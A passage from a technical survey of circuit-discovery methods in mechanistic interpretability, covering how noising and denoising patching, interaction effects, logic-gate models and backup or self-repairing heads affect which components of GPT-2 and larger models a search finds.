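| IOI | the two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | new names throughout, with none repeated | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Agreement on a gender-bias task is in the middle, at 0.603. In larger models, agreement can fall almost to zero, dropping to 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

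The two IOI results come from the same model and task. Only the corrupted prompt changed, so the disagreement can't be a property of the circuit alone. The formula for INT predicts this, since $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are both small when the prompts are similar. It also explains why an early patching study of gender bias, which changed a single pronoun, found almost no difference between the two scores and assumed that there was no interaction.

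Using very similar prompts reduces the need to account for INT, but it can hide some components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploratory patching, because they help to isolate what each component tracks, and larger changes for confirming a finished circuit. If the change only swaps the two names, one of them still occurs twice, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same on both prompts. Noising then ranks none of the four Induction Heads in the top 26. With new names and no repetition, noising ranks head 5.5 second out of 144, but these prompts also make the scores depend on context.

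### Test models with almost no interaction

Researchers often test search methods on models whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, makes this possible by compiling a human-written program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two such models, one that reverses lists and one that computes proportions. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when they patched with zeros, but did poorly when they patched with corrupted activations.

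Perfect recovery on a Tracr model is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a trained one. Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables that the program gives it. Altering one variable therefore doesn't affect operations that use others. An interaction can arise only when one operation combines the altered variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for instance when it compares two counts.

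Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection of models for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Most of these programs therefore lack the main difficulty for methods that score components one at a time, so success on them probably overstates how well such methods would do on GPT-2.

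### From one head to a group

Noising several heads at once introduces a second kind of interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the expansion from group screening also holds when heads are noised instead of removed. The individual effects in that expansion already contain INT, so context enters the expansion twice, once in each head's own score and again in the interactions between heads in the group.

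For example, across 1,000 pairs of prompts, with new names in each corrupted prompt, noising the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Noising all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads does less damage in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain the result.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the gap. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the score by 1.44, so they normally push towards the right name. If their effect simply added to the circuit's, noising both groups would lower the score by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The measured interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which reduces the total drop to the observed value, apart from rounding. This means that once the circuit is corrupted, noising the other heads raises the score by 1.08, so they are then pushing towards the wrong name.

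The individual noising scores of the 26 heads inside the circuit add up to 5.66, about a fifth more than their joint effect of 4.75. That error is tolerable for many purposes, but it is the net result of much larger interactions that partly cancel. The four S-Inhibition Heads form 36 pairs with the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads. All 36 interactions are negative, and they add up to −3.49. The eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover all have positive interactions, which add up to 2.62.

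*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that the effects of randomly chosen heads roughly add up on this task, whereas the Name Movers and their backups together have almost twice the effect that their individual scores predict. Interactions seem concentrated among heads with related functions, which are the ones a circuit search is meant to find.

### Which heads each score ranks too low

Noising and denoising also fail on different parts of the IOI circuit. The table gives the scores of ten heads and, in brackets, their rank among all 144 from most helpful to most harmful.

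| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.197 (8) | 0.991 (3) | 0.794 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
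| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | 0.021 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underrates the heads that write the answer. Head 9.6 copies the correct name to the output, yet it ranks 142nd, near the bottom of the list. Ranking by absolute size would keep it but wrongly mark it as harmful to the task. Noising also ranks several backup heads very low.

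Later heads probably explain part of the mismatch. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, normally lowers the score. Once all three Name Movers are corrupted, noising 10.7 lowers the score by 0.27 instead of raising it, so the head now helps. Corrupting a Name Mover therefore removes its contribution but may also reduce how much later heads counteract it, in which case the net change understates the Name Mover's contribution.

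Denoising underrates the heads that supply information to other heads. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads in its top 26, while denoising ranks only head 5.5 that high and places the others as low as 139th. These heads identify which name occurs twice, but no name is repeated in the corrupted prompt. Restoring one of them adds a correct signal while the model's other signals are still wrong.

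Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". Noising any of these parts breaks the answer, so noising finds the whole chain. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone does, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Denoising therefore finds only a cross-section of the circuit, in this case the neuron, and misses the head.

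One compromise, based on the mirror-image tests from group screening, is to average the two scores. The averages are 1.43 for head 9.9, 0.31 for 9.6 and 0.55 for 5.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep all three but still miss the Previous Token Head 2.2, whose average is 0.03.

Even these scores describe average behavior across prompts better than behavior on any particular prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs exceeds the absolute value of its mean. The averages are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but a search on a handful of prompts could rank the heads differently.

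Bad individual rankings don't always ruin the resulting circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) finds that ranking heads individually by signed noising scores is still a strong baseline compared with a method that scores heads in sets.

### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

An older description of these failures treats components as inputs to logic gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three arrangements in which components $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed a component $B$. In an AND gate, $B$ works only if both inputs are present. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

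They built all three from a one-layer transformer with two heads, in which an MLP applies a function to the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs. Each head outputs 1, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version, and corrupting a head sets its output to 0. The functions are

$$\text{AND: } \max(0, x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0, 1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0, x).$$

The AND and OR functions bend at $x = 1$, in the middle of the range the heads cover. The ADDER function is straight over its whole range, so it has no interaction.

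| Arrangement | Noising $A_1$ | Denoising $A_1$ | Sum of both noising effects | Noising both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, noising misses the inputs of the OR gate, denoising misses those of the AND gate, and both methods recover those of the ADDER gate. For an AND gate, the individual noising effects add up to more than the joint effect, because the same damage is counted twice. For an OR gate they add up to less, because noising one input alone does no damage. The individual effects add up to the joint effect only for the ADDER gate.

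A search's results also depend on how it uses the scores. The small transformer in which ACDC kept only one of two redundant heads was an OR gate of this kind. Conmy and colleagues tried two other methods on it. HISP, which ranks heads by their gradients, found neither head. With both heads active, the sum is 2, where the OR function is flat, so each head's gradient is zero. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over all components at once, found one of the two heads, along with several parts that did nothing. Conmy and colleagues wrote that many easy fixes exist for the toy case, and that explaining real language models should take priority. They also pointed out that gradient estimates had since proved very effective at finding circuits, though they were no better at OR gates.

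Chen and colleagues extended the test to all three gates and both directions of patching. Greedy search and learned masks recover only one input of an OR gate under noising, or of an AND gate under denoising. Attribution patching recovers neither input in both cases. Which input a learned mask keeps depends on its starting values, much as ACDC's choice depends on the order of its tests, so two runs can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

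The usual checks on a circuit don't detect missing inputs. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore drop the other OR inputs, even if it tests combinations perfectly. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour instead needs every input of each OR gate, but only one input of each AND gate.

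Chen and colleagues address this by running the search in both directions. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked these labels in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection added little damage, removing a single OR connection caused hardly any, and removing two ADDER connections caused clearly more than removing one. This is a fair test because the labels came from altering connections one at a time, while the check altered them in pairs.

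The labels also match what Wang and colleagues found about the circuit. Inputs to an AND gate mostly come from heads with different functions. For example, the Induction Heads depend on both Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. Inputs to an OR gate come almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head.

Across three tasks, removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone. Repeated runs of the combined search also produced more similar circuits. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, pairs found with learned masks differed by about 90 more connections on average when the search used only noising, and pairs found with ACDC differed by about 22 more. However, the combined search's circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues concede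 that this makes it hard to show directly that they are better.

The labels depend on the relative sizes of the noising and denoising circuits, which cannot be determined from the model. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER connections appear only in that circuit and are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of connections, which kept mislabelling acceptably low in their tests. The share of each gate also varies with the search method, so it is poor evidence of how common redundancy is in GPT-2. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of all three gates, while attribution patching and learned masks find far fewer OR connections.

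*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to judge whether two tasks conflict over the same components. OR gates matter to that judgment because a shared component causes no conflict if one of the tasks has a substitute for it.

### Where the gates are too simple

Chen and colleagues' results on what noising and denoising recover assume that no further gates lie between the receiving component and the output, so they don't hold for stacked gates. In the earlier example with heads p1, p2, q1 and q2, two AND gates feed an OR gate, and combining noising and denoising finds none of the four heads. A greedy search would keep one of the two pairs.

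Real components can also overlap partially. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts where the year ends in 01. Removing MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. An OR gate would give two individual effects of zero and an ADDER gate would give no excess, so this pair lies between the two. MLP 2 also overlaps with MLP 3, but removing MLP 2 and MLP 0 together lowers the score by 0.391 less than the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect if MLP 2 relies on MLP 0's output. The earlier account of this circuit described the early MLPs mainly as a chain and did not include tests of them in combination.

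What the researcher patches can determine whether an arrangement of components looks like a gate. Chen and colleagues classify the connections from the three Name Movers to the output as an ADDER, yet one of them, head 9.9, has a denoising score almost nine times its noising score. These findings are compatible because the two kinds of patching change different things. Patching a connection to the output changes only that connection, and the last step of the model mostly adds up what it receives. Patching the whole head also changes the input to every later head, including those that respond to 9.9's output.

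A deeper problem is that a component's effect can change sign depending on the rest of the model. None of the three gates can represent this, nor can any structure made only of them, because adding an input never lowers the output. Head 10.7 lowers the score when the Name Movers are intact and raises it when they are not. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the score when the circuit works and lower it when it doesn't. Giving harmful heads a minus sign wouldn't fix this, because the same head can be harmful in one case and helpful in another.

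One head can also interact in opposite ways with different parts of the model. Noising S-Inhibition Head 8.6 halves the harm that head 11.10 does, from 0.83 to 0.41. Yet 11.10 has nearly the same noising and denoising scores, −0.828 and −0.849, so comparing them would suggest that its effect hardly depends on context. INT measures the response to changing everything around the head at once, so opposing responses can cancel out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend INT as a diagnostic for when to trust an individual score. A large INT is a good reason to distrust the score, but head 11.10 shows that a small INT doesn't rule out strong interactions.

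Measuring every pair would catch that case, but a single number per pair can still misrepresent an interaction among three components. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. When random values replace any missing inputs, the output is wrong half the time, so knowing only one or two of the true inputs doesn't help. Several standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero, although the inputs matter only in combination. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter, which a reader could mistake for ordinary synergy or redundancy between two inputs. The proof covers only this function, and Aghilar and colleagues don't present it as a general impossibility result.

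Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each component three numbers instead of one. The first is its contribution in the least favourable context, which represents what is unique to the component. The second is how much more it contributes alone than in that context, which represents what it shares with others. The third is how much more it contributes in the most favourable context than alone, which represents what it adds only in combination. Name Mover 9.6 has a negative minimum, meaning that in some contexts its presence makes the prediction worse. Calculating the numbers exactly requires testing every combination of components. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads, which form 1,024 combinations, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would form about 67 million.

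## How do backup components escape the search?

A backup component has a small individual effect while the rest of the model works, and a larger one after another component fails. Most searches test components one at a time in an otherwise working model, so they score backups too low. They also underrate the components that backups stand in for, because removing one of those does less damage than it would without a backup. Researchers broadly agree on these observations but disagree about the cause, and the two main explanations call for different searches. Some think backups are dormant and switch on after damage. Others think the same components counteract the main signal all the time, and ablation removes what they were counteracting.

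### Eight heads that appeared after a knockout

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small at once, to check whether they had missed other heads that did the same thing. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those three removed and gave the name Backup Name Movers to the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output. Only four of these behave much like Name Movers in the intact model. Two others copy both names about equally, and the last two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

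A check on faithfulness would not have revealed these heads. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backups, the Negative Name Movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit is off by 0.46, so the circuit that leaves out the backups looks better. They therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ respond alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

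$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $K$ is the three Name Movers, the full model carries on almost as before, while a circuit without backups fails.

A complete circuit has to pass the test for every possible set $K$, and there are too many sets to try them all. The 26-head circuit did well when $K$ was a random set or a whole group of heads. However, a greedy search for bad cases found sets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mix heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Even this circuit therefore leaves out some of the ways GPT-2 small does the task.

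One guess is that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

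For most layers, ablation lowered the leading answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after an attention layer that supported this answer was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

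McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a small ablation effect is ambiguous. A component writes $x$, which equals $u$ on the current prompt, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of later components.

| Arrangement | Later response $f$ | Output with $x = u$ | Output with $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | always $-x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | $u$ | $u$ |

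Component $x$ has zero total effect under both erasure and self-repair. Its contribution never reaches the output under erasure, whereas under self-repair it supplies the whole output, and other components compensate when it is removed. A search that ranks components by the effect of ablating them would drop $x$ in both cases.

The team discovered the effect while working on an automated search similar to ACDC. They warn that ranking components by total effect gives a distorted picture of the intact network. But compensation is usually incomplete, so such a search still has some signal.

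### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, a less drastic change than ablating a whole attention layer and a broader test than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not appear as a drop in the correct token's logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average, but it varied so much between tokens that the logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

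Some of this repair happens without any other component responding. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation step before the output, which divides by the stream's size, magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream by about 2%. The new logit is roughly 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's size so much that the correct logit rises.

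Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. A search that averages over varied text would therefore give most of these neurons low scores.

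Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair is not a serious problem for circuit searches. A search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that losing part of their score to repair rarely changes the decision. They see more risk for borderline components and for narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete. Their argument doesn't cover backups, whose scores are small to begin with.

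Rushing and Nanda question whether "backup" describes a fixed role. On more general text, the IOI backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Movers read, the heads began to move names too. A possible explanation is that several heads can do the job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. In that case, a search over a wider range of prompts might find backups without ablating anything. Anecdotally, Previous Token and Induction Heads don't seem to have such substitutes.

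### Testing each head twice

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the knockout that revealed the IOI backups into a general method. On its prompts, removing the three Name Movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well therefore does 1.9 times the damage predicted from the individual effects.

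The paper also proves that individual tests can miss a backup completely. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. Let $a$ be 1 when head b is active and 0 when a researcher ablates it, and suppose that

$$\text{score} = \text{base} + q + (1-q)\,a.$$

Another head, n, is as active as b but has no influence on the score. In the intact model, $q$ is 1, so the last term is zero and ablating either b or n changes nothing. The gradient for b is $1 - q = 0$, the same as for n. Any method that ranks heads using only each head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect must therefore rank b and n equally. When the main heads are removed, however, $q$ is 0 and b supplies the entire missing point, while n still does nothing.

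More prompts or a more accurate estimate can't solve this problem, because the two heads are identical in everything such a score measures. But the proof covers only that kind of score, not tests on pairs of heads, the model's weights, or what the heads do on other tasks. The real IOI backups are also easier to detect than b, since they already contribute 0.57 before anyone removes the Name Movers.

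To tell b from n, the method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $S$. It then ranks candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z_{\text{intact}} - z_u).$$

Here $z$ is the model's logits after ablating the components in the subscript, and $E$ measures how strongly a change in logits alters the predicted probabilities. The change in a candidate's effect between the two conditions equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, including interactions among three or more components. The method doesn't have to measure each interaction separately, but interactions can cancel in the sum. For GPT-2 small, with 141 candidates, the procedure takes about six seconds on one GPU.

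With the Name Movers as the primary set, the method recovers the eight backups with a score of 0.941. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best ordinary scoring method, a refined form of attribution patching, reaches 0.665, and single ablation reaches 0.603. On average, about 8 of the 133 other heads rank above a backup under the new method, compared with about 45 under the best ordinary one. The top of the new method's list still contains false positives.

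Two controls suggest that the method detects a response to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. The first removes other sets of three heads instead, chosen because they sit at similar depth and their removal does similar damage, and recovery falls to 0.40. The second removes the Name Movers and holds the method's eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that they cannot respond. This lowers the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight, although the results for random sets vary widely.

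Another ranking, based on which heads become active together, does almost as well without removing anything, scoring 0.93. Removing the heads it selects matches the effect of removing the known backups less closely, but its score shows that the intact model contains a kind of evidence about the backups that the proof doesn't cover.

The evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, covering four kinds of head, growth was positively related to how much repair each head did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The paper also reports tests on eight other models from six families, in which heads chosen by the method were added to incomplete circuits for continuing repeated text. These heads helped more than random heads in all eight models, but more than each model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

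The method's main limit is that the analyst must already know the primary set. In the eight-head model from group screening, it would find c1 immediately if given b1, but an ordinary search gives no reason to start with b1 or c1. Trying every head in turn as the primary set amounts to testing every pair, and may still miss a backup that responds only after several heads are removed.

### A dose instead of a deletion

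Ablation compares a component's behaviour only before and after a signal is removed, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when the signal disappears from one that responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the signal in steps. They argue that compensating components already oppose the signal while it is present, and that none switch on when it disappears.

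They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounts for between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then moved the core's activation between its values on the two statements. Suppose a core neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, 6 is a dose of +1, the midpoint 4 is a dose of 0, and 2 is a dose of −1. In general, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

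$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one, here −4.

Standard ablations also differ in dose. Setting the example neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the activation well past the value for the opposite verdict rather than just removing the signal. Replacing an activation with its average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose can be as large as 5.1 for statements whose two activations are close together. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of self-repair because they ablated the same component by different amounts.

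At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. They fitted each unit's contribution with a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal gets weaker. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has a slope of −1.16, and its fitted contribution rises from −2.95 in the intact model to −1.79 at the midpoint. Researchers running an ablation study would see this 1.16 gain and might call the neuron a backup, although it opposes the right verdict at both points.

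Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio probably wouldn't hold for a model's units in general, since the study selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

The 68 units passed a test of whether they respond to the core, but that test did not check whether the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from two intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fits. The fitted lines predicted the results at those doses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Slight curves fitted better, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that this check establishes only that the response is smooth, not that it is straight. A smooth response is still evidence against a sharp switch.

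But a smooth response doesn't rule out a backup that is dormant in the intact model. In the toy model from the proof, b contributes $1 - q$. If a researcher gradually lowered $q$ from 1 to 0, this contribution would rise linearly from 0 to 1. One could describe b as a dormant head that becomes active as $q$ falls, or as a head that always adds 1 while the main signal subtracts $q$. Both descriptions give the same formula, so much of the dispute is about how to describe the response. For a search, the relevant fact is whether the component has a measurable effect before the damage.

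Ahmad and colleagues draw their main results from one kind of task and one answer position. They explicitly leave open the possibility that some components have no connection to the signal in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

### Which IOI backups respond?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the dose experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11: the nine in the published circuit, and 11.6, which they also class as a backup. Seven follow the line, and all seven are counterweights. Negative Name Mover 10.7 has a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The other Negative Name Mover, 11.10, has a curved response that becomes straight when the researchers also control 10.7. The count of seven depends on the comparison setup, and under an alternative setup all ten heads have a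 clear slope.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the same heads with a different method, measuring the effect of noising each backup head with the Name Movers intact and again with the Name Movers noised. The table shows their results beside the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues found.

| Backup head | Change in its effect after the Name Movers are noised | Slope in the dose experiment |
|---|---|---|
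| 9.0 | at most 0.02 | same layer as the core |
| 9.7 | – | same layer as the core |
| 10.1 | at most 0.02 | −0.004, not clearly different from zero |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012, not clearly different from zero |
| 10.10 | at most 0.02 | −0.018 |
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |

In both experiments, heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most strongly and 10.1 hardly responds. Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working. These three do a similar job, but the evidence that they take over when the Name Movers stop working is weak.

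This is partly because Wang and colleagues selected backup heads that had a large direct influence after the knockout, without requiring that this influence had grown. Also, heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so removing 9.6 and 9.9 can't change what 9.0 or 9.7 outputs. Name Mover 10.0 is in a later layer, so removing it can't change their outputs either. Any change in their measured importance must come from later layers or the final rescaling.

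Among the heads that do respond, each explanation fits at least one. Head 10.2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are disabled, roughly as expected of a nearly dormant backup. Head 11.2's effect goes from −0.36 to 0.24, so it is a counterweight that works against the right answer until the main signal disappears.

### What each explanation implies for a search

To find a dormant backup, the search has to remove the components it found the first time and then test the rest of the model again, including the layers it had discarded. Better individual tests in the intact model won't find it. This second search works best when the first has found all the primary components. In the IOI circuit, the backups respond more strongly as more Name Movers are removed, so a search that had found only one of the three would get a weaker signal.

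A counterweight is easier to find, because it already has an effect in the intact model. The search only has to keep components that harm the score as well as those that help. A researcher could also use the weights to list candidates before ablating anything. In the four models that judged statements, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to rank higher in strength of response, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This comparison doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it misses influence that travels through attention patterns.

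Finding heads such as 10.1 and 10.10 requires neither approach. Their effects hardly depend on the Name Movers, so lowering the search threshold could reveal them, though it would also let in more irrelevant heads.

Searching by layers makes layer 9 look less important than it is. The layer contains two of the three Name Movers, but six of the eight backups are in layers 10 and 11. Ablating layer 9 therefore removes most of the Name Movers but leaves most of the backups able to compensate.

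Rescaling is easier to deal with, because a researcher can hold the normalisation at its original value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this, its recovery of the IOI backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

### Repair in larger models

Most of the evidence on individual backups comes from GPT-2 small. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how repair changes with size while trying to explain why compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely or removes some of them, can do more harm to large models. They ran the IOI task on six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. In each model they removed heads that copy the correct name and split the resulting loss as follows:

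$$\text{output loss} = \text{lost direct contribution} - \text{released suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{rescaling}.$$

Released suppression comes from heads like 10.7, which lower the correct name's logit less after the damage. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs.

After losing a contribution of 0.5 logits, the smallest model (410 million parameters) recovered fully and ended 0.05 above its original score, while the largest (12 billion) remained about 0.38 below its own. One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release, about 5% of the original logit difference compared with about 25% in the smallest. The trend isn't smooth, since the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters also recovered fully in a second experiment. Size also isn't the only factor. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of its losses at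 middle layers, although on a different task and after whole layers were ablated.

Gupta and colleagues also hid the copying heads' output from selected later heads while every other component still received it. The suppressors reacted much as they do to a full ablation, but the backups hardly reacted. Suppressors therefore seem to respond directly to that output, as the dose account describes. Backups seem to depend on wider changes in the model, so a search that follows only direct connections from the main heads could miss them.

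Larger models still have backups. In the second experiment, the 12-billion-parameter model lost a contribution of about 0.8 logits, and the net response of its attention heads was only 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented the 34 most responsive heads from changing, the loss grew by 0.30. Those 34 heads cover 90% of the positive response, while nine heads cover the same share in the smallest model. Helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in the larger model, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

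If these results hold for other tasks, main components should be easier to find in larger models, because backups compensate less when the main components are removed, and the backups themselves should be harder to find. The extra loss of 0.30, shared equally among 34 heads, is less than 0.01 each, or about 0.2% of the model's original logit difference. A search that found the main heads and then repeated its tests without them could still discard nearly all of the backups because each has too little effect.

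## Does the search find the mechanism, or one of several?

The eight-head model from group screening has two equally good circuits, d1 with b1 and d1 with c1. A greedy search keeps whichever of b1 and c1 it tests second, so it returns one valid circuit and gives no sign of the other. ACDC similarly kept only one of two redundant heads.

The search also returns more components than the behaviour needs. It keeps a1 and a2 because removing either one alone changes the score, although removing both would not. A more careful search could remove this surplus pair, but it still couldn't choose between b1 and c1, because the two smallest circuits are the same size and equally accurate.

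### Four grades of minimal circuit

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove what different searches guarantee about the circuits they return. They call a circuit faithful if it passes a fixed test, such as staying within a set distance of the full model's output, and distinguish four grades of minimal circuit. The examples in the table come from a toy network with six nodes. The last column applies their results to the 32,923 connections in ACDC's graph of GPT-2 small.

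| Grade | Requirement | Example | Search that reaches it | Tests for 32,923 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | all six nodes | binary search for how much of an ordered list can go | at most 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | repeated passes until nothing more can go | up to 542 million |
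| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | one pass, if the test is monotonic | 32,923 |
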